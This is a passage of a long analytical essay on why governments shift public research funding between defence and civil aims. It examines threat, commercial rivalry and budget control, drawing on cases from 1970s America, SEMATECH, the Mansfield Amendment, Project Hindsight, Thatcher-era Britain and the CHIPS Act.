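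Europe's turn to defence research is harder to date. The European Commission proposed a European Defence Fund in 2017, three years after Russia annexed Crimea. The fund began in 2021 with nearly €8 billion for seven years, about a third of it for research and the rest for development. It was therefore already running when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. National budgets account for most of the increase since then. The European Defence Agency put its members' spending on defence research and development at €13 billion in 2024 and expected about €17 billion in 2025. The OECD's figures for 2024 are consistent with this.

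The Union's main research programme, Horizon Europe, has €95.5 billion for 2021–27 and may fund only work focused on civil applications. In January 2024 the Commission published options for supporting dual-use research, one of which was to drop that restriction in parts of the next programme. In July 2025 it proposed a €175 billion successor for 2028–34 that would admit dual-use projects. This could bring a lot of research closer to the military without changing the defence share, because a sensor developed mainly for farmers would still count as agriculture even if an army later mounted it on a drone.

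### Danger and invention across countries

The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor has the most developed theory of how threats affect technology. In *National innovation rates*, Taylor (2007) questioned the usual view that some countries are more inventive because they have better domestic institutions. His book *The Politics of Innovation* (2016) proposes "creative insecurity" instead. New technology creates losers as well as winners, he explains in an excerpt published by Georgia Tech, and the losers use politics to slow it down. A serious external threat makes their resistance harder to sustain, because the country needs the technology to protect itself. Innovation should therefore be faster where external threats outweigh domestic tensions.

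In *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, Taylor (2017) compares countries' innovation rates from 1975 to 1995 with how far their conflicts escalated, from no military action through threats and displays of force to war. Higher levels of threat went with more innovation, but all the correlations were below 0.35, so none by itself accounts for more than about an eighth of the variation. Taylor also compares innovation between 1970 and 2010 with scores for 34 countries, which range from 1, where domestic tensions dominate, to 5, where external threats do. Taylor measures innovation mainly by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cite.

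A country gets a higher external-threat score if it has a longer recent history of foreign conflict, but also if it has few strikes, low economic inequality and a heavy dependence on imported food and energy. Some of these might help innovation for reasons unrelated to danger. For example, a country with few strikes and little inequality may be a good place to do research.

Patents are also only indirect evidence of how governments spend their research budgets, and Taylor's theory of creative insecurity gives the threat view uncertain support. He counts economic insecurity alongside military insecurity. A country that can't feed or fuel itself needs exports to pay for its imports, and new technology helps it to earn them. Taylor's material shows Japan as one of the most innovative countries, yet defence took only about 4% of its public research budget in 2000. If creative insecurity explains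 Japan, then a government that feels threatened can turn to commercial research as readily as to weapons.

Brummer (2020), in *International Relations and National Innovation*, separated general innovation from military innovation, again using patents. Threats had a significant positive effect on both, while alliances had one only on general innovation. The alliance result would fit West Germany and Japan, which lived under American protection and excelled at making cars. Brummer also found that threats, alliances and innovation determine one another. A country's new weapons may alarm its neighbours, whose response then becomes the threat that justifies its next military budget, so it's risky to treat threat as purely external.

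### What the economists assume

*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) deals with budgets more directly, though it examines a different question, whether public research money leads firms to spend more of their own or merely replaces it. Simply comparing industries that receive more and less public money would mislead, because governments may favour industries that are about to grow anyway or rescue ones in trouble.

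They solve this by multiplying the change in a country's total defence research spending by each industry's usual share, which gives a predicted change for each industry. If aerospace normally gets 40% of the money and textiles 1%, a national increase of $1 billion gives a predicted increase of $400 million for aerospace and $10 million for textiles, however well either industry is doing that year. They argue that wars and international tension drive the national total, so the predicted amounts vary for reasons that have little to do with an industry's prospects. Economists call this kind of predictor an instrumental variable.

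Using data on industries in OECD countries and on individual firms in France, Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% rise in public research funding for an industry raised private research spending there by around 5%, and that productivity gains followed. A shift in public funding toward defence therefore also draws some of firms' own research toward the industries that supply armies.

This research assumes that geopolitics drives the big swings in the defence budget. That is a reasonable description, but the paper doesn't test it and so can't prove the threat view. The method needs only a national total that doesn't respond to the fortunes of particular industries. It would work equally well whether the total rose because of an invasion or because a hawkish president won an election on some unrelated issue. Successful lobbying by aerospace firms, however, would be a real problem for the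 method.

### The 1970s

The Soviet Union had fewer than 300 intercontinental missiles in 1966 and about 1,500 by 1972, more than the United States had. American spending on defence research fell by about a quarter after inflation between 1967 and 1972. If threat sets the balance, the United States should have raised the defence share of its public research funding in the early 1970s.

The table shows the percentages of federal research money reported by Brooks. It combines space with defence because the space race was largely a product of the same rivalry.

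| Fiscal year | Defence | Space | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 53.4% | 23.9% | 77.3% |
| 1971 | 52.0% | 19.6% | 71.6% |
| 1976 | 50.2% | 15.1% | 65.3% |
| 1981 | 55.3% | 8.1% | 63.4% |
| 1984 | 70.2% | 4.2% | 74.4% |

Between 1969 and 1976, when Soviet forces were growing fastest relative to American ones, defence alone fell by only three points, but the two together fell by twelve.

People who hold the threat view reply that budgets respond to the danger governments perceive, and that détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers, had reduced that danger. The superpowers signed their first treaties limiting nuclear weapons in May 1972. Perceived danger later rose again. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to the military, and spending on defence research started to recover the following year.

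This explains the middle of the decade well but its beginning poorly. The decline began in about 1967, when the United States had nearly half a million soldiers in Vietnam, and talks on limiting nuclear weapons did not open until November 1969. Brooks attributes the decline to the cost of the war. The Korean War had loosened the limits on research spending, but the Vietnam War tightened them. The first step of the mechanism therefore depends on a political decision about how to pay for a war. By 1969 Congress was also trying, through the Mansfield Amendment, to restrict what research the military could fund.

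The claim that perceived threat drives funding also needs evidence of perception that is independent of the budget, or it could explain any budget. Intelligence estimates are one possible source, and they support the claim for 1976 but not for 1983. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976, yet American funding for defence research kept rising for years afterwards.

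Sapolsky and Gholz (2021), in *The defense innovation machine*, offer a reason why research funding might not follow threat estimates. They attribute America's huge investment in defence research to an unusually strong political concern about casualties, rivalry among the participants in its defence innovation system, and the country's openness to immigrants and new ideas. They say alarmist warnings about falling behind come from a thriving system for assessing threats. The missile gap of the late 1950s would be an example, since it turned out to favour the United States.

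Their argument concerns the level of American spending more than its changes over time, and a constant dislike of casualties can't explain why defence research fell after 1967 and rose after 1977. But it differs from the threat view on what should happen when a rival collapses. If fear of the Soviet Union drove the research funding, most of it should have ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, whereas if internal rivalry and a dislike of casualties drove it, much of it should have continued.

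## The view that commercial rivalry and slow growth set the balance

A third explanation of shifts in public research funding holds that governments turn research toward the needs of industry when growth slows and foreign firms win markets. Foreign rivals can worry a government without threatening to attack it. Japan was an American ally throughout the 1970s and 1980s, yet its car and chip makers alarmed Washington.

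The view explains changes in American patent law rather well. It explains budgets less well, because the defence share of American public research funding peaked in 1986, when worry about Japanese competition was high.

### How lost markets could redirect research

Business executives usually want the government to stay out of their affairs. They may change their minds when they start losing to foreign firms whose governments help them, which is how Rycroft and colleagues explained the growing support for technology policy among American executives. In 1994 the United States imported $166.4 billion more in goods than it exported, and $67.3 billion of that deficit was with Japan. Rycroft and colleagues also reprinted a list of fifteen technologies, from robots to video recorders. It credited American research with starting thirteen of them, but by 1994 Japan led in eight and shared the lead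 in two more. (The list gives the United States the automobile, which Germans may dispute.)

Universities joined in because they wanted research money, and a promise of jobs is easier to sell to a legislature than a promise of knowledge. *The Emergence of a Competitiveness Research-and-Development Policy Coalition* (Slaughter and Rhoades, 1996) describes how a bipartisan coalition came to support commercial competitiveness as a reason for public research. Ron Cowen, a reporter for The Scientist, counted two new lobbying groups of high-technology firms, universities and trade associations in a single winter of the 1980s. About three in ten members of Congress joined a new Caucus on Competitiveness.

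Even the president of the National Association of Manufacturers, which had long fought government control of business, endorsed federal research on manufacturing in a letter quoted in *America's Emerging Technology Policy* (Branscomb, 1991). Lewis Branscomb, a physicist and former chief scientist of IBM, thought a broad consensus was forming that government could pay for "pre-competitive" research, which is useful to a whole industry but not profitable enough for any single firm to fund.

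The coalition offered liberals an active government and conservatives private ownership of the results. Cohen and Noll (1995), in *Privatizing Public Research*, compare this bipartisan appeal to that of defence before the Soviet collapse, and note that President Clinton's research policy mostly continued President Bush's. The coalition's purpose looked like a good candidate to replace defence as the main reason for public research, if any civil purpose could.

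### Carter's laws and SEMATECH

The American response began in the mid-1970s, when productivity was stagnant and oil was expensive. Congress passed two of the best-known measures in 1980, after President Carter's review of industrial innovation.

The Bayh-Dole Act let universities and small firms own the patents on inventions they made with federal money. Before that, the government usually kept these patents. A university could now license an invention to one company, which had more reason to develop it if competitors could not copy it. Cohen and Noll report that the patent income of major research universities grew a hundredfold from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. The Stevenson-Wydler Act gave federal laboratories a legal basis for more commercial work, and amendments in 1986 and 1989 let many more of them sign joint research agreements with companies.

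Neither law required much new spending, which probably helped them pass. Cohen and Noll say that Carter's broader proposals led to virtually no change in federal research priorities or budgets. He did obtain money for specific projects, but these served defence and energy.

Later measures followed the same pattern. Issues in Science and Technology's *Deep Competitiveness* lists the main ones, including a tax credit for research, lower taxes on companies and capital gains, and the Small Business Innovation Research programme. That programme required agencies to set aside a fixed share of their existing research budgets for small firms, so it changed who did the research more than it changed the research's aims.

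American firms had invented the integrated circuit, but by the 1980s Japanese firms had most of the world market for DRAM, the standard computer memory chip. In 1987 a group of American chipmakers founded SEMATECH, a consortium for research on manufacturing methods. The government contributed about $100 million a year in new money through the Department of Defense. The official reason for the funding was that American weapons should not depend on foreign chips. The member companies mainly wanted to win back their customers, and they chose the projects, with one representative of the department's research agency on the board.

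The SEMATECH subsidy was meant to help American firms compete with Japanese ones, but because the Department of Defense paid it, it raised the defence share of public research funding. The effect was tiny, since $100 million was less than 0.3% of defence research money in 1986. Still, it shows that a high defence share does not necessarily mean a government cares little about commerce.

### Why the new programmes stayed small

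Civil money for competitiveness came later, when a 1988 trade law created the Advanced Technology Program to share the cost of risky industrial research with firms. The program received $10 million in fiscal 1990 and $200 million in 1994, and Clinton wanted $750 million a year by 1997. Cohen and Noll estimate that the government spent at least $3 billion in 1994 on subsidies for joint industrial research, including the joint agreements at federal laboratories and the Pentagon's Technology Reinvestment Project. They put this at about 10% of federal support for civil research. Since defence still took more than half of all federal research money, it was less than 5% of the total.

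Total federal research spending, adjusted for inflation, had been falling since 1987, and the new programmes did not make up the loss. Cohen and Noll doubted that they ever would, mainly for political reasons. When one American company builds a new missile, its rivals stay in business, or can at least hope to win the next contract. But a subsidy that helps one computer company succeed hurts others, which then complain to Congress. Failed projects are also embarrassing, and large ones are hard to close because they employ people. Subsidising a whole industry avoids the complaints, but the firms may then stop competing with each other.

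Cohen and Noll also thought the economic case for steering research toward industries that face imports was poor. Higher productivity benefits a country whether or not it trades the product, they argued, so favouring these industries means passing over better uses of the money. One programme, for example, funded research to help American textile makers compete with cheap foreign labour. An industry is a particularly bad choice if its wages will stay low and imports will stay cheaper whatever the research achieves.

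After Republicans won Congress in 1994, many of them demanded an end to the Advanced Technology Program. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *From Technology Politics to Technology Policy*, some wanted to return to the 1960s, when military research dominated federal spending and firms were supposed to rely on its by-products. They did not succeed, but the programme never reached the size Clinton had planned.

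Slow growth may also limit public funding for commercial research. It gives governments a reason to pay for such research, but it reduces tax revenue. In the United States, the rising cost of pensions and medical care was also squeezing other programmes. A government in that position will naturally prefer patent reform to a large new research budget. This explains the American record better than the simple claim that slow growth moves money toward industry.

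### What Germany and Japan did differently

The economist Henry Ergas contrasted two kinds of technology policy, and Branscomb used the contrast to explain why American science had not protected American firms. In "mission-oriented" countries such as the United States, Britain and France, government agencies develop advanced technology for their own purposes, mainly defence, space and nuclear power, and expect industry to adopt what it can use. "Diffusion-oriented" countries such as Germany, Switzerland and Sweden focus on spreading technology through existing industry, for instance by training engineers, setting technical standards and helping small firms adopt new methods.

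Branscomb thought very little of the technology developed for American military and space programmes reached most American firms. Only 30 to 35% of the scientists and engineers in industry worked in research and development. The others designed production systems, improved processes and kept equipment running. In Japan many of the best engineers chose to work in factories, while in the United States the best students expected to work in research.

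If this diagnosis was right, more commercial research was not the obvious cure for American industry. A country could respond to Japanese competition by improving its technical colleges without changing its research budget. The rivalry view therefore gives stronger grounds for expecting governments to help industry than for expecting them to change how they divide research money.

Japan does not fit neatly into either of Ergas's groups. Its government subsidised joint research by computer and chip companies, and later the Fifth Generation computer project, but it funded a smaller share of national research than the governments of other leading economies did. Defence played almost no role. Cohen and Noll argue that joint research appealed to Japanese firms because the government also let them form cartels and kept foreign competitors out, so they could keep the profits. Most Americans who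 wanted to copy the research programmes did not want to copy the cartels, which had meant high prices for Japanese consumers.

Ergas's contrast also counts somewhat against the rivalry view. All these countries went through the slowdown of the 1970s, and most had industries that competed with Japan's. Yet in 2000 the defence share was still far higher in Britain and France than in Germany or Japan. This evidence isn't fully independent, since a country with large weapons programmes is mission-oriented almost by definition. But it suggests that the old differences between countries largely persisted under similar commercial pressure.

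### Britain's opposite answer

British governments had worried about industrial decline for longer than American ones. Flanagan and Keenan (1998), in *Trends in UK Science Policy*, write that Harold Wilson's Labour government, elected in 1964, created a Ministry of Technology partly to counter the distorting effects of heavy defence research. Many suspected that military projects were taking engineers whom civil industry needed. The government also cut defence research and cancelled several large projects. Of all the cases here, this comes closest to commercial aims displacing military ones, though the government also doubted whether research produced growth and was looking for savings anyway.

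Margaret Thatcher's government faced a similar worry in the 1980s and did nearly the reverse. In 1987 it responded to a critical House of Lords report on civil research by reorganising its scientific advice, without promising more money. It then announced that it would stop funding research it considered "near market", arguing that firms should pay for work that would soon bring them a profit. Nelson and Arrow's argument about market failure supports the same conclusion.

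The government said it would move the money from a commercial aim to basic research, at a time when foreign competition was supposed to be pushing governments the other way. But there may have been little money to move. Flanagan and Keenan cite a suggestion that redundancy payments and other costs of the change used up much of the savings, and say it is unclear whether basic science gained substantially.

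The emphasis had changed again by 1993, when the government's White Paper *Realising Our Potential* said that "the major challenge facing the UK today is an economic one". It asked the research councils, which fund university science, to consider both whether the science was excellent and whether industry could use the results. A new Office of Science and Technology was to coordinate this, but it directly controlled only about a third of civil research spending and no military research spending. The White Paper could therefore change how a council chose between two chemistry projects, but it had little power over how Britain divided its spending between chemistry and fighter aircraft.

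British and American ministers therefore responded to similar competitors with different policies. Rivalry led both governments to consider funding industry, but whether they did so depended on what ministers thought firms should pay for themselves.

### The argument from China

China is both a commercial and a military rival of the United States, so Americans can use the same fact about China to argue for both civil and defence research. Supporters of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 did this with semiconductors, which are used in both phones and missiles. The act provided about $52.7 billion for the chip industry, of which $39 billion was for building factories rather than research. About $11 billion was for research and development through the Department of Commerce over five years, an average of $2.2 billion a year, or roughly 1% of federal research money.

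The "science" part of the act mostly authorised spending, including large increases for the NSF, to about $15.6 billion in fiscal 2024. Congress then appropriated about $9.1 billion for that year, less than the NSF had received the year before. Fear of China had persuaded members of both parties to authorise the increases, but it did not persuade Congress to fund them.

The White House made the argument again in July 2026 in *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report to the president from the director of its science office (Kratsios, 2026). Kratsios says that China's research spending has risen over twenty years from a negligible fraction of America's to full parity. The parity holds only "by some metrics" and after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. He points out that even the Soviet Union had a much smaller economy than the United States. He adds that American research helped create lithium-ion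 batteries and the most advanced chip-printing machines, but that Asian firms now dominate the battery supply and a single European company makes the machines.

Kratsios also worries about slow progress, though more about the productivity of research than that of the economy. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. His remedies include research consortia in which competing companies solve shared problems. *Science: A Long Wave*, an essay from Arizona State University's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes, objects that the report jumps from 1945 to 2026 and leaves out the half-century in which the United States tried many such remedies, including SEMATECH.

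The report is mainly about who should receive research money and how. *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists* (Chow, 2026) describes a plan to redirect billions of dollars within a federal research budget of about $200 billion. Moving a grant from a university to a new kind of institute changes the recipient, and perhaps the work, but not necessarily the aim. It has also become harder to argue for more public spending on commercial research, because American companies now spend around $700 billion a year on research.

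### The timing

The American budget series allows a rough comparison of three periods. Changes are in current dollars, and the last column gives the approximate rise in prices over each period.

| Fiscal years | Main rivals | Defence research | Civil research | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–86 | Soviet Union (military), Japan (commercial) | +167% | +13% | +45% |
| 1986–2000 | Japan until the early 1990s, then none of comparable size | +17% | +148% | +40% |
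| 2017–24 | China (both) | +84% | +34% | +25% |

Commercial rivalry may add civil research money without taking any from defence. The Advanced Technology Program and the joint research agreements fit this reading, since they were additions to the civil budget. But the evidence suggests that rivalry with Japan added a few billion dollars a year at most. American civil research funding fell by about a fifth after inflation between 1979 and 1986, while Japanese firms were taking over the memory chip market. The large civil growth came later, and health research took the biggest part of it. Much of that growth also came after Japan's economy had stalled in the early 1990s, when fear of Japan was fading.

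The other reading is that a rival state increases both budgets if people see it as a danger to both security and trade. This better fits the years since 2017, when both budgets grew faster than prices and defence grew faster than the other. The defence share had its largest recent rise between fiscal 2022 and 2023, just after Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act. This reading also helps explain SEMATECH, whose supporters got money for a commercial problem by presenting it as a military one. The comparison is weak, however, because it rests on very few rivals and the same years included a pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

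The second reading seems more likely for China, but it makes commercial rivalry an unpromising way to move research money out of military aims. When the rival is also a military threat, defence research gains funding too. Alarm over Japan, which was not a military threat, led to many laws but fairly little money. A country that wants the defence share of its research funding to fall would need something else to hold the defence budget down while commercial research grows.

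Even the claim that rivalry with China protects civil research is in doubt. According to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?*, the president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the NSF by more than half, NASA by 23%, the Department of Energy's Office of Science by 15% and the National Institutes of Health by 12%. At a House hearing on the Kratsios report that July, covered in IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China*, Republicans cited competition with China in support of the administration's strategy, while Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, cited it in opposing the administration's treatment of research.

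## The view that protest, legislatures and budget control set the balance

Both sides of a budget dispute can cite a rival such as China in support of their case, so someone still has to decide between them. A fourth explanation is that public research funding shifts when one of the people who control the budget acts, often for reasons that have little to do with science, such as an unpopular war, a shortage of cash or a quarrel between ministries.

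The usual example is the United States in 1969. Students were protesting against military research on campus, and a Pentagon study had cast doubt on the military value of basic research. That year Congress barred the armed forces from funding science they could not connect to a military purpose, though the sums involved were small.

### Who can move the money

In the United States, the president's budget office limits what each agency may request. Some congressional committees authorise programmes and can attach conditions to them, while others provide the money. Agency officials then choose the projects. Any one of these groups can usually stop a project, but starting one requires nearly all of them to agree. If budget control sets the balance, projects should therefore be cut faster than they are replaced.

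Moving money from military to civil research is especially awkward because it takes two decisions by different people. The committees that wrote the defence bill could forbid the navy to pay for astronomy, but they could not give the savings to the NSF, whose money came through a separate bill.

On this view, cuts should also follow the political calendar more closely than any change in the outside world. The squeeze on research under President Johnson began before most of the campus protests, and the attack on civil technology programmes followed the Republican victory of 1994.

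### The protests of 1969

On 4 March 1969, scientists and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) stopped work for a day to discuss the misuse of science, especially by the military. In April, Stanford students spent nine days occupying a laboratory that did secret electronics research for the armed forces. In November, demonstrators at MIT picketed the Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed the guidance systems for the navy's nuclear missiles.

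*Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, says such protests forced some universities to change their policies. Stanford ended secret research on campus and gave up control of the Stanford Research Institute, which did a lot of military work. MIT made the Instrumentation Laboratory independent in 1973, under the name Draper Laboratory.

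Draper went on designing missile guidance for the navy. Only the protesters who wanted the research moved off campus, rather than stopped, had succeeded. A budget table would show no change, since the same department was paying for the same work with the same aim.

Protest may still have influenced the budget indirectly, by giving legislators a reason to act. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate and a critic of the war, thought that universities depended too heavily on military money and that civilian agencies should pay for science without a clear military use. But Congress was also tightening its control over the Pentagon generally. *Public Law 91-441* (1970), the defence act passed that October, withheld $283 million for the F-111 bomber until the aircraft had passed structural tests, and $200 million for the C-5A transport until the Pentagon explained how it would spend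 the money. It also restricted where the army could start building missile defences. So legislators might well have questioned the research budget even without student protests.

### Project Hindsight

Doubts about basic research came from inside the Pentagon too. In July 1965 Harold Brown, its director of research and engineering, ordered a large study of what the armed forces had gained from their spending on science and technology. Teams of specialists compared 20 weapons and other major pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer and a transport aircraft, with their predecessors. They traced each advance in the newer designs to "events", the study's term for a new idea together with the work that first tested it. Each team had about three months, and together they found 710 events.

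*Project Hindsight* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, was favourable to defence research as a whole. It found that 95% of the useful knowledge came from work that the Department of Defense had supported, directly or indirectly. The department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology during most of the period, while industry and other agencies had spent about $6 billion in the same areas. If useful knowledge had been proportional to spending, about 40% would have come from outside the department.

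Chalmers Sherwin, a former Pentagon research official, and Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, published a summary in *Science* in 1967. A recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the 710 events. Undirected research, which aims to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem, accounted for only two events, or 0.3%.

The figure was a poor measure of what basic research is worth, though it was ideal for anyone who wanted to cut the military's share of it. The teams counted only advances over an earlier weapon and only contributions made after the Second World War. By the study's estimate, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon and some undirected research took 20 or more, so the window was too short for much of it. Sherwin and Isenson added that undirected science seems to reach engineers mostly through established theories,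 handbooks and university courses. An engineer's use of Newton's laws to guide a missile did not count as an event. According to the final report's own preface, "the study did not examine the role of basic science".

The NSF paid for a rival study, TRACES, which followed civilian innovations such as the contraceptive pill and the video recorder much further back. It classified about 70% of the events it found as research without a practical mission, and most of that research was done more than 20 years before the innovation. Each agency had paid for a study that favoured its own kind of research, and its interests may have influenced the result. Both studies could still be right, since a better torpedo may need less new science than the first oral contraceptive.

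Congress could read Hindsight's early results from 1966. The final report is dated October 1969, a month before Mansfield's amendment became law, but the Pentagon restricted its circulation until September 1970.

Hindsight offered an argument for making military research more military. Many protesters wanted the military out of science. A rule that the armed forces may fund only research with a military purpose could satisfy both the protesters and those who accepted Hindsight's argument. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made the efficiency argument in a review of the Air Force's basic research, saying that money spent on work far from the service's mission left less for work close to it.

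### The Mansfield Amendment

The amendment became section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969) on 19 November 1969. It barred spending money authorised by that act on any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The act authorised $7.2 billion for research, development and testing in fiscal 1970.

Nobody defined "a direct and apparent relationship". In December the deputy secretary of defence told the services to get a written statement of each project's military purpose and to end the projects that failed the test. In April 1970 a Pentagon official told auditors that he saw no need for specific criteria. Others said that nearly any project could pass if somebody chose the right phrases.

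Mansfield asked for an audit, and GAO published *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* that June. The table gives the report's figures for basic research. The last column shows how much fiscal 1970 money the disqualified projects had received or expected.

| | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | Fiscal 1970 money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | $0.4 million |
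| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | $3.9 million |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0 |

The services therefore disqualified 434 projects, or 6.5% of the total. Only 220 of these involved money for fiscal 1970, totaling $8.8 million. That was about 2% of the military's $379 million basic research budget and roughly 0.1% of the $7.2 billion. Most of the $8.8 million had gone to contracts already funded or to the services' own laboratories, so the Pentagon cancelled only $2.2 million of planned spending that year.

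One year's funding understates the loss, because many of these projects had run for a decade or more and would probably have continued. The 72 Air Force projects with fiscal 1970 money had received nearly $19 million in earlier years. The cuts were also concentrated, so the figure of 2% does not reflect the loss in the worst-hit fields. The Air Force disqualified 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects, and the Navy decided to drop its programmes in fundamental physics and elementary particle physics.

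Other decisions depended heavily on who reviewed the project. In the navy's general physics programme, the first two levels of reviewers disqualified five of 200 projects, and their superiors raised the number to 47. In Air Force astronomy, a cautious committee with no astronomers rejected 88 projects, but a senior official reinstated 73 of them because he saw uses in communications and surveillance.

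The navy also ended 14 years of research on preventing tooth decay, on the ground that most sailors did not stay long enough for it to matter. The Air Force dropped a study of the whistling swan, meant to help aircraft avoid the birds. (The auditors mention one reported collision, in 1962, with a civilian aircraft.)

ARPA passed all its projects, but GAO questioned this, especially the approval of a $9.6 million project to build computer tools for behavioural scientists, which seemed a better fit for the NSF. ARPA's director told Congress that he and his deputy had already pushed the agency toward military needs in a review that began in late 1967.

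The strict test applied to only one year's funding. In *Public Law 91-441*, Congress required only a "potential relationship" to a military function, instead of a direct and apparent one, and let the secretary of defence decide whether a project had one. The new test applied more widely, covering research funded under any act and the independent research that defence contractors charged to the government. But a willing secretary could probably have approved almost any physics project under it.

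### What the National Science Foundation received

The 1970 act also declared it "the sense of the Congress" that the government should spend more on basic research and that a larger share should go through the NSF. The declaration provided no money, but the administration had already raised its NSF request for fiscal 1971, and GAO noted that this would help the foundation support good projects that other agencies had dropped.

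The National Science Foundation's *Annual Report 1971* (1972) shows that grants for individual research projects rose from $161.7 million in fiscal 1970 to $174.6 million in 1971. The director, William McElroy, wrote that every discipline had gained, but that some of the increase, which he did not quantify, only made up for support that other agencies had been forced to drop.

| Field | 1970 ($ million) | 1971 ($ million) | Change |
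|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 28.2 | 31.1 | +2.9 |
| Astronomy | 5.8 | 6.4 | +0.6 |
| Mathematics | 12.7 | 12.9 | +0.3 |
| Biology | 40.9 | 43.4 | +2.5 |
| Social sciences | 15.4 | 17.4 | +2.0 |
| All other fields | 58.8 | 63.4 | +4.6 |

Physics, astronomy and mathematics, where the military had ended some of its largest or longest-running projects, received less than a third of the increase. Nearly half of the gain in physics, $1.4 million, went to the National Magnet Laboratory at MIT, which the Air Force had funded. The NSF was evidently rescuing some military-funded science, but it was also following its own priorities, which that year included biology, engineering, oceanography and the social sciences.

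The largest known transfer of laboratories came later. DARPA's *Materials Science* recounts that ARPA set up twelve university laboratories for materials research, starting in 1960. The NSF took over the programme in 1972. The amendment does not seem to have forced the transfer, since ARPA had disqualified none of its projects and the strict test had by then been gone for more than a year. ARPA had apparently decided that it no longer wanted to run the laboratories, perhaps because it expected more trouble from Congress or wanted to spend the money on something closer to a weapon.

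The NSF was also changing because the Nixon administration wanted research directed at national problems such as pollution and education, and many in Congress agreed. In 1971 the NSF opened a directorate for applied work, with about 10% of the foundation's budget for fiscal 1972. Its main programme, Research Applied to National Needs (RANN), covered environmental and social problems as well as promising technologies.

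Some of RANN's work was not new. It absorbed existing programmes on weather modification, earthquake engineering and enzymes, and the transfer of some projects to RANN held down the figures for engineering grants in 1971. But the National Science Foundation also estimated that its spending on applied research rose by about $10 million that year, to $42 million. Meanwhile, it awarded no new graduate traineeships and suspended a programme that helped universities build up their science departments. Research therefore gained funding relative to training and institutions within the foundation, and the armed forces played no part in this shift.

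### The amendment and the longer decline

The decline in American defence research began in about 1967, two years before the Mansfield Amendment, although scientists who lost military grants in the 1970s often blamed the amendment. ARPA also began turning toward military needs in 1967. American consumer prices then rose by nearly half between 1969 and 1975, so a programme with the same dollar budget in both years lost about a third of its purchasing power without anyone voting to cut it.

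The size of the cuts supports the same conclusion. Annual defence research spending fell by $3.2 billion, after inflation, between 1967 and 1972. The disqualified projects, at $8.8 million, equal about 0.3% of that fall. Even if their real cost were five times as large, they would equal only about 1.4%.

People who give the amendment more weight reply that GAO's audit of existing projects missed most of its effect, because the audit could not count proposals that nobody wrote. A programme manager who has just defended 40 projects line by line will hesitate to fund another mathematician whose work has no obvious use for the navy, and a mathematician who hears about this will apply somewhere else. The National Research Council takes roughly this position. It accepts that many managers probably just rewrote their project descriptions, but concludes that the amendment, and the mood behind it,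 led government to expect useful results from research sooner.

Computing offers some support for this view. ARPA's computing office, which also funded artificial intelligence, kept growing in the early 1970s, but after 1971 most of the growth went to exploratory development rather than basic research. A general shortage of money would not by itself produce that pattern, but new managers might have. George Heilmeier, who came from industry to run the agency in 1975, pressed hard for applications.

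Military funding for mathematics and computer science reached its lowest point in two decades in 1975, about five years after Congress softened the legal test. If the legal wording had been the main obstacle, funding should have started to recover sooner. Fear of Congress may have lasted longer than the law, but nobody has a good way to separate the effect of that fear from the effects of inflation, the end of the war and a change of managers.

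The amendment probably had little effect on the defence share of public research funding, but more on the kinds of research that defence money supported. It gave officials a reason to drop nuclear physics or astronomy first when they had to make cuts. The overall decline would almost certainly have happened without it.

### Rothschild's customers

Britain changed how it controlled research money at about the same time, and students played no part. The Conservative government elected in 1970 wanted to run central government more like a business. One of its new advisers was Victor Rothschild, a zoologist who had run research at the oil company Shell and now led a policy unit in the Cabinet Office. His report, *The Organisation and Management of Government R and D*, came out in November 1971.

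Rothschild's main idea was the customer–contractor principle, which held that a ministry needing applied research should decide what it wants and pay a laboratory or research council to do the work as a contractor. Until then, the councils had received most of their money as grants from the education department and had largely chosen their own projects. Rothschild proposed giving part of the budgets of the agricultural, medical and environmental councils to the ministries responsible for those subjects, which would then buy research from the councils.

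The government accepted a smaller version in 1972. It planned to move about £20 million a year by the mid-1970s, half of it from the Agricultural Research Council. The Ministry of Agriculture had wanted more control over that council for some time, and this rivalry was one reason the government was reviewing the system. After the report appeared, senior scientists who wanted to keep the old arrangement filled the letters page of *The Times* with protests, but they did not stop the change.

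The British transfer was larger and more deliberate than anything the Mansfield Amendment achieved. A British cabinet with a majority in Parliament can take money from one body and give it to another in a single decision, whereas Congress had needed one set of committees to stop the navy's spending and another to increase the NSF's. This fits the budget-control view well. (A defender of the doctrine view could claim the case too, since Rothschild's principle came before the money moved. But the principle had the advantage of an author who worked for the prime minister.)

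However, the shares of the research budget hardly needed to change. The Ministry of Agriculture could pay for the same wheat research as before, and none of the £20 million came from defence. The ministries also varied in how well they commissioned research. The health department had trouble working out what medical research to order, and in 1981 it returned its share of the money to the Medical Research Council.

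## What happened to defence research money after the Cold War

Rothschild's reform moved money only between civil bodies. Governments had a far larger opportunity to redirect research money, this time out of defence, when the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989 and the Soviet Union dissolved two years later. Politicians promised a "peace dividend", the savings that governments could now make on their armed forces and spend elsewhere.

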